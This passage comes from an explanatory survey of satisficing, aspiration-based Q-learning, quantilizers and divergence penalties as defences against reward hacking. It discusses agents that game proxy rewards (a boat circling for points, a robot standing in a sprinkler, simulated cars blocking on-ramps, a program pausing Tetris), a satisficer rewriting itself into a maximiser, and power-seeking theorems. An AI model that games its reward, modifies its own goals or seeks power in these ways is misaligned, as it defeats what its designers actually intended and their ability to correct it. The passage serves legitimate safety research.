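Reverdy and colleagues derived a logarithmic lower bound for satisficing too. Michel shows that it doesn't apply, because their proof is based on a problem in which the agent must find every arm above the threshold, whereas a satisficing agent needs to find only one. *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2023) also gives the constant bound, which requires τ to be strictly below the best mean and gets worse as τ approaches that mean.

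It also gets worse if a bad arm is only just below τ, because the agent needs about 1/Δ² tries to tell. With a continuous range of options, such as prices, some are always just below. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem with an algorithm called SELECT, which works in rounds:

1. An ordinary bandit algorithm runs for a while, and SELECT picks one arm at random from those it played.
2. SELECT plays that arm many times to get a good estimate of its mean.
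3. It keeps playing the arm as long as a cautious estimate, the average minus a margin for error, is at least τ. If the estimate drops below τ, a new and longer round begins.

For a typical bandit algorithm, each round starts with about four times as many steps as the last. The expected satisficing regret stays constant as the number of steps grows. Up to logarithmic factors, it is proportional to 1/(μ* − τ), where μ* is the best arm's mean reward and τ is the threshold, so halving the gap roughly doubles the regret. An agent can therefore meet a modest threshold with little regret, but gains little from satisficing when the threshold is near the maximum.

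Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs* extends the constant bound from bandits to environments in which actions change the state. Their algorithm estimates a model of the environment and computes the best policy for that model. If the policy's estimated average reward is at least τ, the agent follows the policy for a while. Otherwise, it collects more data about every state and action.

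### When no arm reaches the threshold

If τ is 5 in the example, no arm is good enough, and Michel's simple algorithm ends up choosing at random. It earns an average reward of 2.7 when it could have earned 4. Satisficing regret can't guide the agent here because it grows in proportion to time whatever the agent does.

Some algorithms therefore switch to maximising. Michel's general algorithm checks whether any arm could plausibly have a mean above τ. If none could, it uses UCB1, a standard method that always plays the arm with the highest plausible mean, and the algorithm's ordinary regret then grows logarithmically. SELECT has the same ordinary regret as the bandit algorithm it runs internally, up to logarithmic factors. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's algorithm has a similar guarantee for environments with states.

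This is sensible if more reward is better. But if the reward is a faulty proxy, a designer who sets the threshold too high gets the maximiser that the threshold was supposed to replace.

One rule behaves differently. Risk-sensitive satisficing, which Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse as a model of animal and human choice, gives each arm the value

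(share of tries so far) × (average reward − τ)

and always plays the arm with the highest value. If some arm is above τ, the rule favours arms that the agent has already tried often. If every arm is below τ, a large share of tries makes an arm's value more negative, so the rule favours arms the agent has neglected. Shinriki and colleagues compare this to foraging animals, which tend to prefer a reliable food source when they expect to get enough and a variable one when they don't.

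If the threshold is unattainable, the agent keeps exploring this way and never commits to the best arm. It keeps evening out the values, so each arm's share of tries ends up inversely proportional to its shortfall. With means of 1, 3 and 4 and a threshold of 5, the shortfalls are 4, 2 and 1, and the arms get about 14, 29 and 57 percent of tries. In simulations by Shinriki and colleagues, adjusting the threshold to the evidence reduced regret.

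They also show that the rule works like a Bayesian estimate in which τ is the starting guess for every arm. When the agent stops playing an arm, the arm's estimate drifts back towards τ, even though the agent keeps all its past results. For example, if τ is 9 and an arm has averaged 4 over ten tries, its estimate is 6.5 after 20 steps in total and 8.5 after 100. The agent may therefore return to an arm it had good reason to reject.

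### A shorter search can still end at a hack

Satisficing regret treats all arms with means above the threshold τ as equally good. Suppose the arm with a mean of 3 is the intended behaviour and the arm with a mean of 4 is a hack. If τ is 2, an agent that always plays the hack has no satisficing regret.

The algorithms tend to favour the hack over the intended behaviour. Michel's simple algorithm plays the arm with the highest average reward, so it will usually choose the hack. SELECT draws its candidate from the history of an algorithm that plays the arm with the highest average reward more and more often. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's agent tests only the policy that maximises reward in its model. Under risk-sensitive satisficing, the hack has a surplus of 2 and the intended behaviour a surplus of 1, so the agent stays with the intended behaviour only if it has already tried it more than twice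 as often as the hack.

This is a sensible way to save exploration, because an arm far above the threshold is the easiest to confirm. Michel found that satisficing algorithms also compete well with standard ones at ordinary reward maximisation. This is an advantage when the reward is sound, but it also suggests that these algorithms often end up at or near the arm with the highest reward.

Simon's seller comes closer to being neutral. If an agent tries options in random order and keeps the first one that passes, its chance of ending up with a hack is

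h/(h + g)

where h is the number of hacks that pass and g is the number of honest options that pass. How far a hack exceeds the threshold makes no difference. In the example the chance is one half, whereas a maximiser that has learned the means always picks the hack. The protection comes from the order of search, though, and a learning algorithm that improves its policy by following the reward doesn't search in random order.

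### Thresholds that only steady the learning

Some methods use a threshold during training and then drop it. In Q-learning, a common type of reinforcement learning, the agent estimates a value Q(s, a), which is the return it expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. After each step it moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Early in training the estimates are noisy. The maximum tends to pick out whichever is too high, and the error spreads to earlier states.

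Çiftçi (2025), in *Sat-EnQ*, limits this by capping the value of the next state at B(s′) + m, where B(s′) is a running estimate of the returns the agent has achieved and m is a small margin. Four small networks learn with this cap. A larger network learns to reproduce their average, then trains further with ordinary Q-learning, without the cap.

In ten runs on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, Sat-EnQ averaged a return of 354, compared with 249 for a standard deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network. Half of the DQN runs failed to reach 50 percent of the best possible return, while every Sat-EnQ run reached it. On Acrobot, where an agent must swing up a two-part pendulum and gets little feedback until it succeeds, Sat-EnQ scored the minimum of −500 every time, while DQN averaged −80. Çiftçi attributes the failure to cautious updates that prevented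 exploration. Another possible cause is an extra term in the training loss. Çiftçi describes this term as discouraging values above the threshold, but the formula penalises values below it, which would push the estimates for good and bad actions towards the same level.

Sat-EnQ raises the cap as the agent improves and removes it in the final stage. It is therefore a way to train a more reliable maximiser, and its CartPole results are not evidence that a threshold restrains an agent.

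### Mixing actions to hit a target

Dumas, whose work Jobst Heitzig supervised, changed Q-learning so that the agent aims for τ instead of the maximum. If some action has a value of exactly τ, the agent takes it. Otherwise it chooses at random between the action whose value is closest above τ, with value Q⁺, and the action whose value is closest below, with value Q⁻. It picks the higher one with probability

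p = (τ − Q⁻)/(Q⁺ − Q⁻)

For example, if three actions have values of 4, 9 and 20 and the target is 10, the agent takes the action worth 20 with probability 1/11 and the action worth 9 otherwise. This is the same kind of lottery as the boat's mixture of circling and idling, except that the agent repeats it at every step.

The agent also needs a target for each later step. The simplest solution is to fix how ambitious it is everywhere. Dumas calls this setting the local relative aspiration, λ, and the target in state s becomes

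min Q(s, a) + λ (max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a))

The agent minimises its return when λ is 0 and maximises it when λ is 1. The learning rule is the usual update with the maximum replaced by this target, computed for the next state. For any fixed λ, the table-based version converges to a stable set of values.

However, λ doesn't tell the designer what return to expect. In one example, the agent first chooses whether to enter a second state, where it can collect either 20 or nothing. Once there, it expects 20λ. It enters with probability λ, so its expected return from the start is

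λ × 20λ = 20λ²

At λ = 0.5 this is 5, a quarter of the maximum. The effect grows with the number of decisions. If the agent had to make twenty such choices in a row, even a λ of 0.9 would give only 20 × 0.9²⁰, or about 2.4. The relationship is linear only when actions don't affect which states come next, as in a bandit.

A designer therefore can't choose a λ that keeps the agent safely below the level where hacking starts. As Dumas notes, a λ below 1 guarantees only that the agent doesn't fully maximise the reward, and the agent may still get close enough to the maximum to exploit it.

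### Passing the target on

The alternative is to set a target for the whole episode and update it along the way. The obvious way to update it, used in the Pong experiments, is to subtract each reward from the return still needed.

Dumas shows how aiming at a set return can fail. An agent with a target of 10 and no discounting takes a first action that leads to one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, it has already received 15. Subtracting this from its target leaves −5, which it can't reach, so it finishes with 15. In the second state, it has received 1, so it aims for 9 more, gets it and finishes with 10. The average is 12.5 rather than 10 because the agent does nothing in the second state to compensate for overshooting in the first.

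Aspiration rescaling makes the two branches balance. Besides Q, the agent learns an upper value, Q_high, which assumes that it will take the highest-valued action at the next step, and a lower value, Q_low, which assumes the lowest-valued one. After taking action a, it works out where its expected return lies between the two:

λ′ = (Q − Q_low)/(Q_high − Q_low)

The agent then sets its next target at the same relative position between the lowest and highest values available in the new state. This target is always feasible because it lies between two values the agent can achieve. If the estimates are correct, the targets also average out to the right amount.

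Suppose that in the second state the agent's only alternative to collecting 9 is to collect nothing. Then Q_high is (15 + 10)/2, or 12.5, and Q_low is (15 + 1)/2, or 8. For a target of 10, λ′ is 2/4.5, or 0.44. The agent therefore aims for 0.44 × 9, or 4, in the second state, and takes the 9 only 44 percent of the time:

| Return of the episode | Subtracting rewards | Aspiration rescaling |
|---|---|---|
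| 15 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 22% |
| 1 | 0% | 28% |
| **Average return** | 12.5 | **10** |
| **Average squared distance from 10** | **12.5** | 35 |

Rescaling achieves the target average by making the agent deliberately fall short in some episodes to offset its luck in others. Subtracting rewards does better here on squared distance from the target, because it brings every episode's return as close to 10 as possible. If a designer cares about each episode, subtraction's failure to hit the target average may not be a flaw.

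Rescaling also requires more accurate value estimates than ordinary Q-learning, which works well as long as it ranks the actions correctly, even if all its values are too low. An agent that aims for a specific return needs the values themselves to be accurate, and rescaling needs three sets of accurate values, each of which depends on the others during training.

### Did the agents do the task?

Dumas tested these methods with neural networks in three environments: a bandit that the agent plays for a fixed number of rounds, a boat race on a small grid, and an empty room with a goal in one corner. He trained each agent ten times, measured its average return over 100 episodes per run, and scaled returns so that the best possible return was 1.

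Across fixed values of λ, the return rose linearly in the bandit, as expected, and appeared quadratic in the other two environments. In the empty room it was noisy, and it dropped at λ = 1, where the agent should have done best, because the underlying DQN was unstable there.

Aspiration rescaling was also unstable. Early in training, the networks' values were too low, which led the agents to poor strategies that they got stuck in as exploration decreased. In the bandit, correcting for the low values unintentionally made the agent maximise its reward early in training. Dumas then blended rescaling with plain subtraction, the method it was meant to replace, in different proportions and tested each blend on ten targets. The average return was closest to the target when the blend was mostly subtraction.

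A later version trains two agents with fixed values of λ, one low and one high, and uses their value estimates as lower and upper bounds. The designer can then change the target without retraining. After 100,000 steps, both agents had settled on their policies in the bandit and the boat race but still underestimated their values. After a million steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction in those two environments. It still did poorly in the empty room, possibly because the low agent stayed in a corner while the high agent headed for the goal, so the two learned about different states. Dumas concludes that the method isn't yet stable enough to replace ordinary maximisation.

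These tests measured only whether the average return matched the target, not whether the agent achieved the true objective, even though reward hacking was the motive for the project and the boat race is a standard example of it. The boat gets 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow and −1 for any other move. If it repeatedly backs off an arrow and enters it again, it earns 2 points every two moves without making progress round the course. On a course where arrows alternate with plain tiles, sailing round properly earns the same. No target for the return could distinguish the two behaviours, so hitting the target exactly doesn't show that the boat sailed the course.

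In the empty room, the reward itself is sound. It is 0 for failure and otherwise

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken/maximum steps)

so an agent that aims for 0.5 has to do the task badly. It can arrive after about 56 percent of the available time, or go straight to the goal in roughly half of the episodes and fail in the rest. A target below the maximum therefore produces stalling or failure in a task where maximising would have been harmless.

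### Aiming for several things at once

Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise. It describes goals as ranges for measurable quantities, such as keeping global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. The project rejects ordinary satisficing because, it argues, the agent still has an objective of which more is better and only stops partway towards the maximum, and Goodhart's law still applies. But a range is also a target for a measure. It removes the incentive to go to extremes but doesn't ensure that the measure stays accurate. For example, an agent that could tamper with the thermometers could keep recorded warming within the range while actual warming exceeded it.

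The project's most developed algorithm, presented in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), handles several quantities together. The agent receives a set of acceptable average totals for these quantities. For a shopping robot that should buy ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each, the set contains every combination of oranges, apples and total cost in which the fruit adds up to ten and the cost is at most ten euros. The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable results is also acceptable.

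The algorithm first finds a few reference policies, one more than the number of quantities, whose average totals surround a point in the acceptable set. With two quantities, these totals are the corners of a triangle, and the agent can reach any point inside it by mixing the three policies. At each step, the agent picks an action and a new acceptable set for the steps that follow. To get the new set, it moves the old one to where that action can reach it and shrinks it if necessary. It chooses the probabilities of the actions so that the average of the new sets lies inside the old one. Because every new set is feasible, the agent avoids the trap of the −5 target.

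With a single quantity, the sets are intervals. Suppose the agent should average between 9 and 11. It first selects an action that allows an average between 0 and 6, and lowers its target interval to 4–6. To compensate, it selects another action that allows an average between 14 and 20, and raises the target interval to 14–16. Taking each action with probability one half keeps the overall average between 9 and 11. The agent can use any rule to select the first action, so a designer can combine Dima and colleagues' method with separate safety criteria for choosing among actions.

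An instruction to average at least 9 would correspond to an interval from 9 up to the maximum. As the intervals shrink over an episode, their upper ends can fall below the maximum of the later states. An agent that starts as a satisficer in Simon's sense may then begin to avoid maximising.

The guarantee is exact, but it holds only if the agent knows the probability of every transition, the environment is finite, and no state can occur twice in an episode. It also covers only averages, so the agent may still combine a hack with idleness. In the one-quantity version, the reference policies are the ones with the lowest and highest possible totals, so the agent computes the maximising policy and may use some of that policy's actions as counterweights. In experiments on randomly generated decision trees, Dima and colleagues measured how quickly the algorithm finds reference policies, but they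 didn't test whether the agent avoids reward hacking.

### Can language models hold a target?

A language model can be given a target as a plain instruction, with no change to its training. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini could follow such instructions over 100 steps. In one test, the model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each step, the model chose how much to add and earned 1 point per unit added. But if the quantity was more than 10 units off target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. The model saw all its earlier actions and their results.

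Both models largely succeeded with one quantity, including by adding nothing when the level needed to fall. With two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, both models often did well at first but then let one quantity rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, then added to the second at nearly every step until it was more than 200 units too high. In another, it increased the amount it added to one quantity by five units at almost every step. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time, and that quantity was 10,984 units above its target.

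No reward maximiser would do this, although it looks like reckless maximisation. At step 99 the model gained 325 points for what it added and lost about 110,000 for being off target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose designed the tests so that the best-scoring behaviour was also the desired behaviour, and they say the failures only resemble specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. They suggest, among other explanations, that the models began to copy the pattern of their own earlier actions instead of responding to the situation.

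A further test had the models build up two totals, with diminishing rewards for each and a penalty for imbalance. They could add ten units per step between the two. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its units at first, but from step 11 it put everything into the first total, which ended at 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. A hint about the need for balance improved the results but didn't prevent such failures.

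Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each test ten times per model and identified the failures by reading the logs. They published examples of failures but no overall failure rates, so it is unclear how common the runaways were. Both models were small and from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer models. The tests do show that a model can hold a target for dozens of steps and then lose it, so a short test can miss this failure.

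## Choosing among policies that are good enough

A boat that has to average at least 9 points can meet this threshold by racing, by circling, or by mixing either with some idling. If the designer doesn't supply a rule for choosing among these policies, the choice will depend on the details of the learning algorithm.

### Could a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a short forum post, considered an agent that can rewrite its own program. The agent values some quantity U, such as the number of paperclips it makes, and is content once the expected value of U reaches a target. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U, whereas a satisficer sometimes makes a different one, so

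E(U with a maximiser in charge) ≥ E(U with a satisficer in charge)

If a satisficer has any plan that meets the target, it can also meet the target by rewriting itself as a maximiser. When the original plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier option. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers can rule out every variant of this strategy, including one where the satisficer builds a separate maximiser.

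One of the post's readers gave an example in which a satisficer must rewrite itself to meet its target. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because it meets her target, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 and falls short. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally has to become a maximiser before the toss.

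Her trouble comes from applying the threshold separately at each decision. If she chose a policy for the whole game, as a floor on the mean return requires, "refuse the 9" would pass and she wouldn't need to rewrite anything. When several policies pass, she could choose among them by whatever rule she used before.

Outside such cases, the inequality shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable, as it is under any floor on the mean. Whether the agent will become one depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, and Armstrong's conclusion holds only if the agent favours easy ones.

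Whether an agent can meet its target by becoming a maximiser also depends on the form of the target. Suppose the agent's goal is a capped mean, E[min(U, 9)]. Another reader pointed out that a maximiser of U would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is 10. The capped mean of this gamble is practically zero, so such a maximiser would be a poor replacement for the agent. An agent that has to average exactly τ can't always become a maximiser either, because it would overshoot, but it could become one some of the time, just as the boat can hit an exact mean by mixing circling with idling.

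The argument also assumes that the agent can change its own goals or build other agents. A program that learns to steer a boat on a grid cannot do either, but an agent that writes and runs software may be able to.

### Why random choice keeps options open

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that an agent would avoid extreme plans by choosing at random among the acceptable ones. Power here means, roughly, the ability to bring about many different outcomes, so an agent that stays alive and keeps its options open has more of it.

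Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost eats him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. A utility function gives each of the three outcomes a value. Take the values 10, 5 and 0 and assign them in all six possible ways:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser survives | Random satisficer (threshold 5) survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
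| 10 | 5 | 0 | No | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | No | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Yes | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Yes | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Yes | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Yes | 100% |

The maximiser survives in four of the six cases. The satisficer picks at random between the two outcomes worth at least 5, and its average probability of survival is also two thirds. Lowering the threshold to 0, so that every outcome passes, wouldn't change this average. The result is the same each time because two of the three outcomes require survival.

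The general theorem rests on a property that Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. Let A be the outcomes that the agent can reach without gaining power, and B the larger set that it can reach with power. A decision procedure is retargetable from A to B if, for every setting that makes it prefer A, n different rearrangements of that setting make it prefer B, with no rearranged setting counted twice. Among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. The procedure needn't be good at maximising, so the theorem also covers satisficers that pick at random among acceptable outcomes and quantilizers (explained below) that start from a uniform distribution, but not an agent that always goes left whatever the setting.

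The theorem is about counts of utility functions, with every rearrangement given equal weight. Designers don't choose objectives that way, so a result about "most objectives" doesn't give the probability that a particular agent will seek power. The result for satisficers also depends on the agent choosing at random among outcomes, which is different from choosing at random among actions. An agent that presses buttons at random in Pac-Man usually dies early, because most long games require many good moves in a row.

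Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to an inference people often draw from such theorems. That power may help with many goals doesn't imply that agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that the leading defences of the stronger claim fail, including an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues that this one extends.

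The modest claim is enough to raise concern about reward hacking. Murphy's program kept its options open when it paused Tetris, and an agent that chose at random among policies above a performance threshold would have no reason to avoid that kind of stalling.

### Choosing by a safety criterion

Heitzig, of the SatisfIA project, accepts that Turner's argument applies to satisficers and quantilizers, but argues that the agent shouldn't simply choose at random among acceptable policies. A modest goal can usually be met in many ways, so the agent should use explicit criteria to pick a safe one. For example, it could measure how much power or control it has at each step and prefer plans that keep this low. Heitzig also objects to random choice because sampling whole policies may take too much computation in complex environments, and because unsafe policies may not be rare enough among those that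 meet the goal.

The Pac-Man example can test this reply. Suppose the agent picks, among the outcomes worth at least 5, one that leaves it with the fewest options. It then goes left whenever the ghost is worth 5 or 10, and survives in two of the six cases instead of four. At a threshold of 10, only one outcome qualifies, so the criterion changes nothing. A safety criterion can therefore counteract the tendency, but only if more than one outcome meets the threshold.

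Turner also argued that the tendency affects every decision rule that depends only on expected utility. Heitzig doubted this because the argument seemed to him to assume a random choice. The two positions are compatible, since a rule that also measures the agent's power depends on more than expected utility.

A criterion of this kind gives the agent one more measure to optimise. Minimising a measured risk subject to a floor on return has the same form as minimising energy subject to a floor, and the boat that had to save energy raced only as long as circling used more energy than racing. Being eaten by a ghost also scores well as a way to avoid power, although players don't want that outcome. A low-power agent may also have harmful goals. Another participant in the discussion gave the example of an agent whose goal is only a few trillion paperclips, but which still comes into conflict with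 people who would shut it down. Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a separate problem, and thinks that a system should refuse such tasks.

Researchers also use a floor when they want a varied set of policies. They require each policy to earn at least a fraction α of the highest possible return, then maximise how much the policies differ. This near-optimality constraint works well if the reward is sound. In the boat example, an α of 0.9 sets the floor at 26.7 points, so every policy in the set would have to circle in at least 85 percent of episodes, and the search would mainly find different ways to circle.

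### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research organisation, proposed a way to choose at random without treating all options as equally normal. Her quantilizer starts from a reference policy, such as a record of how often people take each action. Call the reference probability of option a D(a). For a fraction q between 0 and 1, the algorithm is:

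1. Rank all options by expected proxy return.
2. Starting from the top, keep options until their reference probabilities add up to q. If the last one would take the total above q, keep only the part that fits.
3. Choose among the kept options in proportion to the probability kept for each.

When q is 1, the agent imitates the reference policy. As q approaches 0, the agent becomes more like a maximiser restricted to actions the reference policy sometimes takes.

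The safety guarantee follows from the last step. An option that the agent keeps whole has probability D(a)/q, an option that it keeps in part has less, and all others have none. So for every option,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now take any outcome E, such as a market crash, and let P(E | a) be its probability after option a. Adding up over all options gives

P_Q(E) = Σ Q(a) P(E | a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) P(E | a) = P_D(E)/q

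A q-quantilizer can make no outcome more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The same bound applies to the expected value of any cost that is never negative, even one the designer has never thought of. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that relying on a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of relying on the reference policy.

A quantilizer also gets the highest proxy return of any policy that respects this limit, because it gives the highest-scoring options as much probability as the limit allows. A policy that exceeds the limit on some option lacks the quantilizer's guarantee on hidden harm, since all of that harm could lie in that option.

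Quantilizing also addresses Armstrong's argument that becoming a maximiser is a good way to reach a threshold. A quantilizer has to choose in the reference policy's proportions, and becoming a maximiser doesn't do that. If the reference policy builds a maximiser once in a million times, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000. But this protection may not last, because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds new agents.

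### The boat with a reference policy

Suppose the boat has a reference policy that races in 50 percent of episodes, circles in 1 percent and idles in 49 percent. Racing averages 9.5 points, circling 29.7 and idling 0, so the reference policy averages 5.05. A quantilizer ranks circling first. With q = ½, it keeps the whole 1 percent of circling and 49 of the 50 percentage points of racing, then doubles both:

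| q | Race | Circle | Idle | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 49% | 5.05 |
| 0.5 | **98%** | 2% | 0% | 9.90 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 11.52 |
| 0.01 | 0% | **100%** | 0% | 29.70 |

At q = ½ the boat nearly always races. As q decreases, the boat circles more often, while its measured return keeps improving. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

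A designer can also set a floor on the mean return and choose the policy with the least KL divergence from the reference policy. If option a has reference probability D(a) and mean return r(a), that policy is

π(a) = D(a) exp(β r(a)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is just large enough for the mean to reach the floor. For a floor of 9, β is about 0.098. This multiplies the weight of racing by exp(0.928), or 2.53, and the weight of circling by exp(2.90), or 18.2. The weights become 1.265 for racing, 0.182 for circling and 0.49 for idling, and dividing by their sum gives 65.3, 9.4 and 25.3 percent.

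With points capped at 10 in each episode, racing averages 9.5 and circling 9.9. Reaching a capped mean of 9 takes a β of about 0.299, so the multipliers are now about 17 and 19. Circling had gained seven times as much weight as racing, but under the cap it gains only 13 percent more:

| Policy | Race | Circle | Idle | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0 |
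| Floor of 9 | 65.3% | 9.4% | 25.3% | 0.22 |
| Floor of 9, points capped at 10 | 92.6% | 2.1% | 5.3% | 0.47 |
| Quantilizer, q = ½ | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0.67 |

Of the policies other than the reference, the one that circles most has the smallest KL divergence from it. A rare hack with a high return can raise the average return with little KL divergence, because the agent can leave the rest of its behaviour almost unchanged. Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy are an extreme version of the same problem.

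With only the cap, the boat would still circle every time; with only the floor, it could either race or circle; and with only the reference policy, it would idle half the time. When all three are combined, the floor keeps the boat from idling, the cap removes most of the reward for circling, and the reference policy favours racing where the capped scores are nearly equal.

This works only because the reference policy already races more often than it circles. If it did each equally often, in 25.5 percent of episodes, the boat with the floor and the cap would circle in 49 percent of episodes and race in 44 percent. The floor also matters, because racing can't average more than 9.5, so a boat with a capped floor of 9.7 would have to circle at least half the time.

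### Where the guarantee runs out

The 1/q limit is relative to the reference policy, so it offers little protection if that policy is unsafe. If the reference policy hacks the reward in 30 percent of episodes and those episodes score highest, a quantilizer with q = ½ hacks in 60 percent. With q at 0.3 or below, it hacks in every episode. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how a designer could estimate its expected cost.

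Long tasks cause a different difficulty, because the factors of 1/q multiply if an agent quantilizes each decision separately. After N steps, a sequence of actions can be up to (1/q)^N times as likely as under the reference policy. For example, a harmful plan might take twenty steps, each an ordinary action that people take half the time. The whole sequence has a probability of about one in a million under the reference policy, but a quantilizer with q = ½ carries it out with certainty if each step ranks in the top half.

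Quantilizing over whole policies restores the limit, since the plan then becomes at most twice as likely. But it also weakens the optimisation. A good plan of twenty ordinary steps would be just as rare, so the agent would usually choose something in the top half of normal behaviour. To find the good plan reliably, the designer would have to reduce q to about one in a million, and the guarantee would then allow a millionfold increase in harm.

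The amount of searching needed grows in the same way. One can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many samples from the reference policy, scoring them and choosing at random from the top fraction q. Finding one option in the top thousandth takes about a thousand samples on average. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, argues that using a generative model as the reference policy adds little optimisation for a lot of computation, and that a bigger model trained for longer would probably be more capable. The formal guarantee relative to human behaviour also no longer holds if the model doesn't reproduce that behaviour exactly.

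Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what kind of error in the reward a quantilizer can handle. Write the true reward as U + I, where U is the proxy and I is everything the proxy leaves out. If I is never positive, and the reference policy loses at most k from it on average, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q

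The guarantee fails if the term I can take any positive or negative value. The demonstrators may offset a harmful action with a very good one, so that the average looks fine. A quantilizer might keep the harmful action, because it scores well on the proxy, and drop the good one. In that case only exact imitation has a guarantee.

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks. In a car-driving task, the proxy rewarded being far to the right instead of reaching the finish line quickly. In a hopping task, it rewarded leaning forward instead of moving forward without falling. In a pinball game, the proxy was the score, and the true reward was the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces and scores indefinitely. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores, taken from collections of 380 to about 3,800 demonstrations.

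The quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximise the proxy, which exploited it in all three tasks. However, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than agents that imitated all the demonstrations in the driving and pinball tasks. The only substantial gain over imitation was in the hopping task, with q at 0.01. The practical results didn't follow the theory closely, since the theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball task, where the quantilizers did worse than imitation. A neural network that imitates a few hundred examples only approximates a quantilizer, and it has fewer examples to learn from as q gets smaller.

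### Penalising distance from the reference policy

Instead of setting a fixed limit, a designer can subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied which distance to penalise. They observe that designers pick proxies that look right for typical behaviour. In traffic, for example, higher average speed usually goes with shorter journeys. They call a proxy reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy.

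Their distance is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the occupancy measures of the two policies:

χ² = Σ η(s, a)² / η₀(s, a) − 1

Here η belongs to the new policy and η₀ to the reference policy. If gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² divergence of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5. Raising the divergence to 4 lowers the bound to −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the old one.

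The χ² divergence penalises a large increase in rare behaviour far more heavily than KL divergence does. Among policies that average 9 in the boat example without a cap, the one with the least χ² divergence races in 80.9 percent of episodes and circles in 4.4 percent, less than half as often as the one with the least KL divergence.

Measuring occupancy instead of action probabilities matters in long tasks. One of the experiments simulates a diabetes patient, with a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step barely changes each action, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy accounts for the states that those small changes lead to.

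Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five environments with each type of penalty at several strengths, using five random seeds for each combination. Besides the diabetes simulator, they used a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator whose proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions, a language model with a small reward model as proxy and a larger one as true reward, and a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the median true reward, and higher is better throughout:

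| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | **−1.15** | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | **−11.17** | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | **−47.6** | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | **16.94** | – |
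| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | **9.17** | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the reference policy. In the traffic task, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could flow freely. Policies trained with the χ² penalty on occupancy did better than the reference policy in every case. The language model gives a single answer to each prompt, which makes penalties on actions and on occupancy equivalent, so the small difference there comes only from using χ² instead of KL divergence.

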